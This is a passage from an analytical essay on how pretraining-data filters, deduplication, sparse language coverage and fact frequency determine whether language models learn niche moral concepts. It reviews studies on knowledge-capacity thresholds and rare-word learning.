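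The rates are so high because, the researchers say, they calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. (The cisgender rates add up to only 77 percent, which shouldn't be possible if every sentence was flagged at least once, so the researchers may have used different thresholds to select the sentences.) This makes the gap harder to interpret. Suppose that, out of every 10,000 sentences about one group, the sexual word list flags 30 and the other filters flag 10 different ones, while for another group the word list flags 100 and the other filters flag 100 different ones. The word list accounts for 75 percent of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50 percent for the second, even though it removes far more text about the second.

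The 76.8 percent figure is far from the share of all writing about transgender people that the list would remove, and we can't infer from the gap how much more of their text it removes. A real difference is quite likely, given what Dodge and colleagues found when they compared C4 with and without the same list.

The audit also compared the filters with the judgement of two linguistics students, who read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the content that the filters flagged. One flagged sentence praised a "baby dyke" and a drag queen as the most compelling characters in a story. The students kept text because, among other reasons, it contained practical information, political viewpoints or first-person testimony. Testimony probably matters most here, because someone describing sexual mistreatment may need the words that a list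 forbids.

The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guardrails (separate models that screen what chatbots receive and write), so the 88.5 percent figure isn't an error rate for filters in general. The two students agreed on 85 percent of their decisions, but much of that could be chance, since both kept most sentences. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

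The audit covers only English, and its evidence about niche moral concepts is indirect because it looks for mentions of identities. A sentence can mention a transgender woman without using any concept from her community, and an essay on compersion may mention none of the identities the researchers searched for. Stranisci and colleagues call the pattern "epistemic erasure". Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that a claim of erasure needs a better alternative to compare with. For a concept, the natural comparison would be between models trained with and without the filter, which the audit didn't attempt.

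### What happens to copies

Deduplication removes documents that are nearly the same. To deduplicate FineWeb2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) compared runs of five words across documents, grouped documents that had many in common and kept one from each group. If fifty websites had copied Kerista's glossary, this method would keep only one copy, but it would keep all of a hundred forum posts that each described compersion differently. Deduplication therefore most reduces the presence of concepts that spread mainly through a stock definition.

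But Penedo and colleagues then put some repetition back. They recorded how many copies each document originally had and checked which copy counts had documents that passed the other filters most often. They favoured documents with those counts, repeating some up to ten times, and this improved the models' scores on their tests. In French, documents with no copies passed the filters less often than average, so each appears only once. A news article that a few sites reprinted could therefore appear ten times as often as a forum post that nobody copied. How much the repetition helps depends on how many times a model must be trained on something before it retains it.

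### Small languages

The same corpus contains little text in most languages. There are more than 7,000 living languages, but in nearly eleven years of crawls, Penedo and colleagues found text in only 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of those combinations had at least 10,000 documents. Some text is lost because the software that guesses each document's language has no label for the right one, so it discards the text or files it under another language.

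Language filters can also remove English text. Lucy and colleagues found that one filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove English-language sites from East Asia as sites from Northern Europe, partly because the pages contained foreign names or mixed languages. A page that explains kaitiakitanga in English with long passages in Māori could be removed for the same reason.

African languages are poorly represented too. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active languages are African, and together they account for less than 5 percent of its articles and less than 0.5 percent of a large web corpus. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each make up less than 0.1 percent of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough, since Keenable found speaker numbers for only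 seven of those languages.

A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. A tenth of a percent of Common Crawl's October archive would be about two million pages. For languages near that level, the size of the corpus might make up for their small share, but the smallest languages have almost no text in it.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to whether its moral vocabulary reaches the training data. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, note that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a much smaller online presence than Icelandic, which has about 320,000. They class 27 percent of the world's languages as "Invisible Giants". The name overstates the finding, because a language qualifies if it has above-median vitality and below-median online presence, which doesn't require millions of speakers.

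The content of the small corpora is a bigger problem than their size. In 70 percent of FineWeb2's language-script combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia websites. A Bible translation shows which local words the translators chose for "sin" and "mercy", but it is probably poor evidence of how speakers judge one another outside missionary settings.

Developers can filter these languages less strictly. For *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss open model, the developers kept only the top-scoring 10 or 33 percent of documents in 20 major languages but chose at random in the others, so a blog in Swahili didn't need a high score to be included. Common Crawl is also working on the problem with *CommonLID* (2026), which tests how well software identifies 109 languages on real web pages. Neither effort helps with concepts that people pass on only in speech. Smart and colleagues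 also warn that collecting more language data without a community's consent could repeat older forms of exploitation.

### Who writes about a group

"Amatonormativity" has more routes into training data than most concepts from small groups. Brake's book, activists' websites and a Wikipedia article all explain it in English. Developers often add Wikipedia to a corpus separately, so the definition can get in even if a filter removes every blog that uses the word.

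"Kaitiakitanga" reaches corpora partly through New Zealand law, planning reports and academic articles in English. Many of these texts are by people outside the communities they describe, so the corpus may contain more text about the concept by outsiders than by people who live by it. The same is probably true of many groups that journalists cover. Bender and colleagues note that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protest and cover dramatic or violent events, so a movement's critics can write most of the text about it.

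Large institutions also write far more than small communities can. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extracted 118 million articles by state media from FineWeb and FineWeb2. If a government and a minority disagree about what the minority's customs mean, the government's version may well be more common in the corpus. Counting how often the word for a custom appears won't reveal whose version each use reflects.

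## How often a fact must appear before a model retains it

A model may retain nothing about a niche word even if the word occurs 3,000 times in the filtered corpus. A model has a fixed number of parameters, so storing information about one subject leaves less room for others. Researchers have mostly studied this competition with plain facts, such as birthplaces and founding dates, because they can mark the answers right or wrong. Moral concepts may behave differently.

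### What a model gains by storing a rare fact

Pretraining lowers the average penalty over the whole corpus. If the logarithm in the penalty has base 2, the penalty is measured in bits, as is the information in a fact. A person's birth month contains log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, if all twelve months are equally likely. Storing the month reduces a model's penalty from about 3.6 bits to almost zero each time a text states it.

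Let f be the fraction of tokens in the corpus at which this fact comes up. Storing the fact lowers the average penalty by 3.6 × f and uses 3.6 bits of capacity, a saving of f per bit. The size of the fact cancels out, so only its frequency matters. The same capacity could instead store grammar or stock phrases, which would save a tiny amount on each of a great many tokens. If that saves more than f per bit, leaving the fact out is the better use of capacity, even if the corpus states the fact thousands of times.

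The training procedure doesn't work any of this out, but its small adjustments should lead there if training goes well and lasts long enough.

### From counting documents to counting bits

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that name both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

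The document counts overstate how often a fact appears. When the researchers read a sample of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a fact with 30 relevant documents may have been stated in only about ten of them.

People who had the source text in front of them did best on the questions about rare things, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on C4 and once on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents lowered accuracy a lot on questions that had many relevant documents in the full C4, but hardly changed it on questions that had few, because the first model had already done badly on those. This makes it likely that frequency itself affects accuracy.

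Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. But this estimate held the training data fixed. The largest models of the time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and some now train on tens of trillions, so a fact that had 50 relevant documents then may well have thousands now.

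Counting how often a fact appears in a real corpus is hard, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. The biographies gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and varied the wording. The researchers could then calculate how many bits a model had stored and how many exposures it had to each fact, counting one exposure each time a text stating the fact occurred in training.

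"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" reports that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, almost regardless of their design, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. If a one-sentence definition of a moral concept takes a few hundred bits, such a model could hold tens of millions of these definitions.

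So limited capacity can't be the whole problem. But those models trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the models stored a twentieth as much about the useful facts after 100 exposures. The reduction shrank with more exposures, to threefold after 300 and 1.3-fold after 1,000.

The twentyfold loss also shrank to twofold when every useful passage began with the same marker, much as every page from one website might begin with its address. The model received no explanation of the marker. A community that writes mostly on one site might benefit in the same way if the developer keeps site addresses in the training text.

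### Biographies mixed with web text

Useful text made up an eighth of the tokens in that experiment, a far larger share than any small community contributes to a real corpus. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) varied the share in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They created biographies of invented people with five attributes each, mixed these with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, and trained models of various sizes from scratch. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it produced the exact ending.

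Models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people, gave these results:

| Biographies' share of the training tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would get about 0.4 percent, so the models had learned nothing at shares up to 20 percent. The change was more abrupt in models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million people to learn about. Their accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30 percent and reached about 80 percent at a share of 40 percent. Model size had a similar effect. With the share held constant, small models learned almost nothing, while models above some size learned most of the biographies.

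Longer training did not solve the problem, even though each biography appeared more often. Gu and colleagues trained a 70M model at a share of 20 percent for about 3,000 exposures to each biography, and its accuracy was still near zero. A 410M model at the same share learned nothing from about 200 exposures. As the researchers lowered the share, the training needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion, but it soon grew exponentially or faster.

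The optimistic argument relies on the size of large corpora to make up for a small community's small share of the text. A corpus ten times the size with the same composition contains ten times as many uses of a rare word, but the word's share of the text stays the same. If the model is too small to learn a word at that frequency, the extra uses don't help.

The effect extends beyond memorized facts. The researchers found similar jumps when models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line, a skill the models could apply to numbers they had never seen.

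### Deriving the threshold

Gu and colleagues compare a model to someone packing a knapsack, who does best to take the items with the most value for their weight. Storing a fact is worth f per bit, as above. To find the value of a bit spent on ordinary web text, they assume that the average penalty on that text falls with the model's capacity M as

L(M) = C + A / M^α,

where C is the penalty that no amount of capacity can remove, and A and α are positive constants. Researchers have often found curves of this kind when they compare models of different sizes. Differentiating shows how much one more bit of capacity saves:

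−dL/dM = αA / M^(α+1).

If the facts make up only a small part of the corpus, a fact is worth storing when f is larger than this amount. The frequency threshold is therefore

f* = αA / M^(α+1).

A larger model has already learned the most useful regularities of common text, so an additional bit of capacity helps less there, and rarer facts become worth storing. The formula also explains why so many biographies appeared at once. They were all equally frequent, so they became worth storing at the same point.

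The researchers tested the formula by making different groups of people appear at different frequencies and finding the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80 percent in models of different sizes. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. Earlier measurements of the penalty on web text had put α at about 0.283, which predicts a power of 1.283, a good match for such a simple theory. The threshold also fell as models grew when the researchers used real questions, with Wikipedia page visits as a stand-in for frequency, though the rate varied between model families.

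By these figures, a model ten times larger has a threshold between 14 and 19 times lower (10^1.152 and 10^1.283).

### Training on less, or in fewer words

The theory suggests two ways to get a model to retain more from a small source. Both make each fact appear more often without increasing the source's share of the corpus.

The simpler way is to remove some of the facts. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training data, the 410M model learned nothing about the 1.28 million people they described. Gu and colleagues then kept only a quarter of the people, with biographies still at 20 percent of the data, and the model got 23.5 percent of the answers right. That score appears to include questions about the people left out, in which case the model had learned nearly all the rest. It got 39.8 percent right with 720,000 people but only 1.2 percent with 800,000, although each biography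 appeared just a tenth less often.

A developer could leave out some birth dates so that the model retains the others, without doing much harm. Doing the same with moral concepts would require someone to decide which communities' concepts to leave out.

The second way is to restate the facts briefly. The researchers continued training a 410M model on a mixture that included real Wikipedia biographies, and replaced some of the prose with entries that gave only a name, a birth date and an occupation. Adding entries equal to a tenth of the biographies' length roughly doubled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned four times as many facts. Entries equal to three-tenths of the length roughly tripled the frequency, and the model learned twenty times as many. Near the threshold, a small increase in frequency can greatly increase the number of facts a model learns.

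The equivalent for a moral concept would be a glossary entry, which is a riskier substitute. If a corpus repeats one-sentence definitions like the aromantic leaflet's often enough, a model might retain the term "amatonormativity" but only half of Brake's idea.

### A word with 3,000 mentions

A word with 3,000 mentions in 15 trillion tokens occurs 0.2 times per billion tokens. How large must a model be to retain it?

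The invented biographies were about 100 tokens long. When they made up 20 percent of the training tokens, each biography appeared about 2.8 times per billion tokens in a set of 720,000 and about 2.5 times in a set of 800,000. The 410M model's threshold lay between these two frequencies, at roughly 13 times the frequency of our word. To lower the threshold to our word's frequency, a model would need seven to ten times as many parameters, or about 3 to 4 billion.

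The same study suggests that this is too optimistic. By the same arithmetic, the 70M models began to learn at 8 or 9 appearances per billion tokens. The 410M model is almost six times larger, but its threshold was only about three times lower, when the formula predicts at least a sevenfold drop. If thresholds keep falling at that slower rate, a model would need about 20 billion parameters to learn the word. Either size is modest for 2026, when the largest open models have more than a trillion. A 70M model would not learn the word, because models of that size learned nothing from biographies thirty times as frequent.

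The formula gives results that are hard to believe for still larger models. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the threshold at which a fact is worth storing would be about 15 mentions in the whole corpus. But the theory assumes that the model has trained long enough to make the best use of its capacity, and 15 exposures may be too few to learn a fact, even if the model has room for it. For very large models and very rare words, the number of exposures is probably a tighter limit than capacity.

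### Evidence that learning is gradual

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues measured the effect of exposures directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (September 2026). They made up 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote hundreds of short texts about each fact, in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, and scattered them through the training data of models with 360 million parameters. They then tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions.

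Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In English it rose from 34 percent with no exposures, a little better than chance, to 96 percent, without a sudden jump. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li on the value of about 1,000 exposures, and the texts here are much more like real writing than their biographies were.

This result seems to contradict that of Gu and colleagues, whose slightly larger model learned nothing from 200 exposures. But the study's 360M models normally trained on 7.2 billion tokens. If the models in this experiment did too, 20 exposures amount to 2.8 per billion tokens, about where the 410M model's threshold lay, and 300 exposures amount to about 42 per billion. Nearly all of the gradual curve would then lie above the threshold, where we would expect learning based on both experiments. The tests also differ, because a model can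 pick "silver-plated bicycles" from four options using a faint association, but it needs the whole fact to complete a birth date exactly.

The experiment mainly tested whether exposures to a fact in one language help a model answer questions in another, and they hardly did. In a model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language helped 0.9 percent as much as one in the language of the question, so 1,000 Arabic texts did about as much for English answers as nine English ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent. Much of the problem comes from the languages using different tokens. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens, facts did not pass from one copy to the other at all.

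Māori uses the same alphabet as English, and both languages write "kaitiakitanga" the same way, so knowledge of the concept probably transfers between them more easily than it would between English and Arabic. Even so, not every Māori text about the concept should count as a full exposure for a model that will answer in English.

Studies with real text find many exceptions to any cut-off. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person, place or thing in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained models on it. They could then check which facts had appeared between any two points in a model's training. They tested a one-billion-parameter model at regular intervals to find which factual questions it had become able to answer and which it no longer could.

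The model retained frequent facts better overall. But in a given interval, it newly learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. The counts restart with each interval, so some of the "rare" facts may have appeared many more times over all of training. The model could also have guessed some answers, such as a person's country, from the name alone. Even so, frequency clearly isn't the only influence. For the most frequent facts, the model did better when a larger share of the texts named both things in the fact outright instead of calling them "he" or "the city".

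Larger models in the study retained more of the facts that appeared at least 100 times, but hardly any more of the rarer ones. The largest model had only a billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether this pattern holds for models a thousand times that size.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, looked for a frequency cut-off in OLMo-7B, an open model whose corpus is public. They tested 1,197 facts in twelve languages. The chance of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of the number of documents that mentioned both halves of the fact, with a correlation of 0.93.

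For English, a threshold of 108 documents best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. Predicting success above the threshold and failure below it was correct for 82 percent of the facts. But the model got about 80 percent right overall, so predicting success every time would have done almost as well. The best threshold ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. In languages with the Latin alphabet, the model got many rare facts right, probably because it had learned them from English text. A document count that ignores language can therefore be misleading.

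### Where large models stood in 2026

The experiments that controlled how often a fact appeared used small models, because each condition requires training a new model. For large models, researchers have to infer how many exposures a fact needs from the questions the models can answer.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. The most obscure tiers include questions about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations, and the model has to name the person's field and something real connected with them. Among 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the overall score.

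The gain varied widely across the tiers. A tenfold increase in size added about 30 points in the fourth tier, but only 7 in the easiest, where most models already did well, and 2 in the hardest. The best closed models scored well above the open ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67 percent of the sixth tier correctly. In the seventh, leading models answered only about 22 to 28 percent correctly, some of them by lucky guesses.

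Li built the tiers by checking which questions larger models could answer and smaller ones couldn't, and discarded questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This guarantees some connection between size and score, but it doesn't explain why the connection held so well across 19 developers, and I know of no reason to doubt its direction.

Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, but between September 2023 and June 2026 the score for models of a given size rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a month, which could be chance. A new small model that runs on a phone may therefore reason well but recall fewer rare facts than a large model that is two years older.

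Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics and scored the lists from 0 to 1 for whether the works were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, this formula accounted for about 60 percent of the variation:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. The score changes smoothly between these two points.

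The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout. By the researchers' formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on both. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model could choose the ten most famous works on climate change from over a million, while the rural topic had only 32 right answers.

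The smallest models still gave answers when their knowledge ran out. Llama 3.2 1B, asked for works on political science, listed Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* eight times with different years. Another small model came up with an author called Smith for all 24 topics. A model that has retained nothing about a niche moral concept may similarly produce a confident definition based on the parts of the word. Conversely, a model can store a fact and still fail to give it when asked.

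### What "threshold" can mean

An average over many facts can rise smoothly even if the model learns each fact suddenly. Suppose a model stores either all or none of a fact, and it is tested on a thousand facts that range from very rare to very common. As models get larger, they reach the size needed to store one fact after another, so the share they store rises gradually. Smith and colleagues explain their smooth curve in much this way. Gu and colleagues saw a jump because they had made every biography equally frequent, and they expect jumps to be harder to see in real collections, where facts vary in how common they are and how easy they are to learn.

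No fixed number of mentions is enough for a model to retain a fact, and models sometimes forget facts that appeared a thousand times in the corpus. The threshold depends on the model's size and on what else is in the corpus, and it looks sharper when the test requires an exact answer.

If niche moral words behave as facts do, today's largest models should retain a word with a few thousand mentions in English, as "amatonormativity" may well have. It is much less certain that they would retain a word with a few dozen mentions, and a small model will probably retain neither.

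## Whether concepts depend on frequency as facts do

Nobody could guess most of the facts in those experiments, such as an invented person's birth date. Moral concepts are less arbitrary. Someone who has never seen the word "amatonormativity" can make a fair guess at what it means, and may already have the idea. A model might therefore learn much of a niche concept at frequencies too low for it to learn birth dates.

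A model needs to store only what it can't already predict. Suppose that, based on the parts of the word, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "amatonormativity" having to do with love. Confirming this takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. Identifying the word's coiner among 10,000 equally likely philosophers takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Storing the coiner's name therefore uses up limited capacity, as storing a birth date does, while storing the link with love uses very little.

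### What the word "amatonormativity" gives away

"Amatonormativity" combines the Latin *amatus*, "loved", with the ending of "heteronormativity". "Mononormativity", the assumption that monogamy is healthier or more natural than the alternatives, follows the same pattern. In each case the first part names what people treat as normal, and the ending suggests the speaker objects. A model trained on many uses of "heteronormativity" might infer that amatonormativity means treating love as the norm.

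A model's guess at the meaning of "amatonormativity" depends on how the software splits the word into tokens. The software picks tokens by how often strings of letters occur, without regard to meaning, so it might split the word into "am-aton-orm-ativity". That would break up both "amato" and "normativity" and give the model less evidence of what the word means.

Even a good guess at the meaning of "amatonormativity" from its Latin root is vague. "Treating love as the norm" could include the love of friends, yet Brake's complaint is that people value friendship too little. The word also doesn't show whether the norm concerns sex. Smith College's *What is allonormativity?* uses a separate word for the assumption that everyone feels sexual attraction. One of its examples is medical staff who treat a lack of sexual activity as a cause for concern. Someone working only from the Latin could easily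 call that amatonormativity, since "amatory" often has a sexual sense.

Definitions of "amatonormativity" also differ in scope. Brake's definition concerns a central, exclusive, amorous relationship. Flight (2022), in *Amatonormativity in the Law*, quotes it but drops exclusivity when restating it as the belief that everyone wants a romantic partner, that this relationship matters most in a person's life, and that anyone without one should be looking. In Smith College's version, people pursue love "especially" through a monogamous long-term relationship, which makes exclusivity typical but not essential.

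A woman who puts two long-term partners ahead of all her friends goes against the norm as Brake defines it, because neither relationship is exclusive, but she largely conforms to it as Flight restates it. A model can't infer from the word which version Brake meant.

A model can learn some of the concept from texts that never use the word. The writers Brake was responding to didn't have the word, but their complaints express much of the idea. Ordinary dating advice also helps, because it follows the norm without naming it, and a model has to learn the norm to predict the advice well.

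Suppose a corpus contains the word for a complaint 3,000 times and the same complaint in other words 300,000 times. The idea is about a hundred times as frequent as its name, so the model mostly has to match a name to an idea it has already learned. This probably helps most with concepts used to criticize the majority, because the corpus contains so many examples of the majority's behaviour. It helps less with kaitiakitanga, since little English text describes or reflects the practice.

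| Part of the concept | Where a model could get it if no text explained the word |
|---|---|
| It criticizes a norm about love | The parts of the word |
| The norm ranks romance above friendship | Complaints and advice in other words |
| The norm demands exclusivity | Other texts show that people expect it, but not that Brake included it |
| A separate word covers sexual attraction | Nowhere |
| Brake coined the word | Nowhere |

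### How well models learn rare words

If word parts and context help, models should have some grasp of words that rarely occur in their corpus. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 models with roughly 125 million parameters, half trained on a corpus of 10 million words and half on one of 100 million.

The researchers had a much larger model write sentences with words from the corpus. They paired sentences whose target words were about equally rare and swapped the two words. In one pair, a magician held an audience in a state of "captivation" and scientists used "spectrography" to study a planet. A model passed if it gave the original sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones, so a model that guessed would pass half the time.

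Accuracy fell from the most frequent words to those that occurred only once, by 32 percentage points for the smaller corpus and 29 for the larger. But even for these rare words, the models stayed clearly above chance.

Algayres and colleagues suggest that the models either used the meanings of the tokens within a rare word or learned the word from a single exposure. A further experiment supports a role for word parts. When they trained a model on the larger corpus with every word as a single token, it did no better than chance on words that occurred once. They suspect that it forgot these words because it had so much other text to fit. A whole-word model trained on the smaller corpus did better than chance on such words, so it must have learned something from context.

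The model probably saw the word more than once, though, because a word that occurs once in a corpus comes up again in each training pass. In this experiment, the warm-up phase alone was long enough to cover the smaller corpus about ten times.

Another result shows a clearer difference between words and random facts. Averaged across tests of meaning and grammar, the models did better on rare words from the larger corpus than on words that occurred the same number of times in the smaller one, even though each made up a tenth as much of the text. In contrast, adding unrelated text made the invented biographies harder to learn. Extra text can help a model learn a rare word by teaching it the surrounding words, but it can't make a random birth date easier to predict.

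The test of meaning was fairly easy. The researchers kept a pair of words only if the larger model could solve it after seeing one corpus sentence for each word, with the word replaced by the made-up "blick". That left only words whose general sense a single sentence can convey. Telling captivation from spectrography also takes only a rough idea of each. A model could pass the same kind of test on "amatonormativity" by connecting it with love, without knowing anything about exclusivity or Brake.

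There is also some evidence that models build moral concepts partly from other moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied six broad categories, such as care, fairness and authority. For each category, the study trained a simple formula to recognize sentences about it from the numbers the model computes while reading. The formula's weights define a direction in the space of those numbers. The six directions were distinct, and this arrangement appeared early in pretraining.

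The study then did the same for dilemmas between two categories, such as a nurse breaking the rules to ease a dying patient's pain. Here the two categories are care and authority, and their directions would account for part of the dilemma's direction. On average, the right two categories accounted for 2.7 times as much of a dilemma's direction as a mismatched pair did, but most of the direction remained unexplained. The estimates are rough because each category's formula was fitted to only 32 pairs of sentences. They are consistent with the idea that a concept's parts help a model learn the concept but leave much of it still to be learned.

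### A frequency test on 1,270 criteria

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, came closer to asking whether frequency matters for concepts. They used 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as "active voice" and the coherence of a story's world, from eight fields that included humour, press releases, mathematics and peer review. Fourteen open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters decided which texts met each criterion. The researchers measured how far each model agreed with the consensus of the others and plotted this against the model's general capability, z. Where agreement levelled off, they described it with an S-shaped curve:

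agreement = L / (1 + e^(−k(z − z₀))).

L is the level that agreement approaches, k sets how steeply it rises, and z₀ is the capability at which it reaches half of L. The researchers fitted z₀ for every criterion and used it as the onset of acquisition. A low z₀ means that even weak models can apply the criterion much as other models do.

The frequency of each criterion's name was estimated by counting its words and adjacent word pairs in Dolma, a public corpus, and averaging the logarithms of the counts. If these concepts behaved like facts, criteria with common names would have a low z₀, so frequency and z₀ would be negatively correlated. The correlation was +0.033, with an interval from −0.022 to +0.088. It was in the expected direction for press releases (−0.18), but in the opposite direction for humour (about +0.13) and creative writing (about +0.12). A smaller test, on 37 criteria that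 the more capable models could apply from the name alone, also found no support for a frequency effect.

Name frequency had almost no effect on when models acquired these criteria. This is much weaker evidence about niche concepts. Spangher and colleagues call name frequency a coarse proxy, because it reflects how often people use common English words as well as how often they use the concept. The terms in "active voice" have a typical count of about 18 million, but most texts that contain "active" or "voice" are not about grammar. Models reached the halfway point for this criterion only at about the capability of the 73-billion-parameter model.

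A bigger limitation is that the names consist mostly of common words. Their terms typically occur about a million times in Dolma. If frequency matters mainly below a few thousand occurrences, as it seems to for many facts, this test could easily miss its effect. The models in the main test also had each criterion's definition in the prompt, so they didn't need to have learned what the name meant. And the criteria concern qualities of texts, such as whether a joke ends in a surprise, which have little to do with how people should treat one another.

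### The criteria on which agreement levelled off

For 65 of the criteria, agreement stopped improving as models became more capable, and it levelled off below what the best models reached on simple rules with checkable answers. Spangher and colleagues link these 65 to "identity and social-group awareness". That category includes parody, the conventions of Australian humour and the customs of fan fiction, which all depend on what a particular group knows. Many niche moral concepts also depend on such knowledge. The names of the 65 were nearly as common as those of the other criteria, with typical counts of about 870,000, so rare names can't explain the difficulty.

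The link with identity is weaker than the description suggests. The identity category covers only about fifteen of the 65 criteria (23 percent), compared with 6 percent of the others. When the researchers refitted each curve without its most capable model, this difference was no longer statistically significant.

The group's membership is also uncertain. One half of the texts gave 92 such criteria and the other half gave 41, and only 15 of the original 65 appeared both times. Two other ways of measuring capability gave 12 and 273 criteria.

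Some of the difficulty came from the texts. Of the 65 criteria, 41 were about humour, and the models had applied them to short Reddit jokes, which can hardly show a comedian's persona or parody a long piece of writing. In a related test, one of the models had to work out a criterion from labelled examples. When published humour pieces replaced the jokes, the model recovered more information about the 41 humour criteria, with the average rising from 0.022 to 0.064 bits, but slightly less about comparison criteria. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 criteria, and agreement was moderate or high for 28 of those.

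Concepts that depend on a group's shared knowledge may be hard for models at any frequency, but the results don't establish this because there are so few criteria and membership is so unstable.

### Where the link is arbitrary

The parts of a concept that nobody can infer, such as which people a custom belongs to, should behave more like facts. Models seem to learn such links much better when the corpus repeats them often.

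*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how models represent factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A model represents a word in context as a long list of numbers. For some relations, the numbers for the subject, s, can be turned into numbers for the answer, o, with one formula, o = Ws + b. The same W and b that take France to Paris also take Japan to Tokyo.

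The researchers tested each formula by using it to change the model's numbers for one subject and checking whether the model then gave another subject's answer. This worked at least 90 percent of the time once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for a model with 7 billion parameters, or 4,000 times for one with a billion, no matter how early in training the model reached that average.

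But a model can know a fact without storing it in this simple form. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the formula worked for 44 percent of these pairs. After five worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter model still named the right constellation 84 percent of the time, far more often than it would by guessing among the 88 constellations.

Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations. If models use a similar formula for words that end in "-normativity", it could help them interpret a rare one, because the first part of the word gives the subject, but nothing in the word indicates Brake's name.

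In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing, 300 times for each topic. They then searched the model's pretraining corpus, Dolma, for documents that mentioned both the culture and the food or clothing item. They counted an item as memorized for a culture if an unusually large share of the documents about the item were closely tied to that culture. The *áo dài*, a long tunic, met this test for Vietnam.

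On average, the model produced about 11 memorized foods per culture but only 2 memorized items of clothing, and it produced no memorized clothing for about 60 percent of cultures. It tended to produce more memorized items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with rank correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Items that the model gave for at least half of all cultures, such as jeans and shirts, made up 91 percent of its clothing answers.

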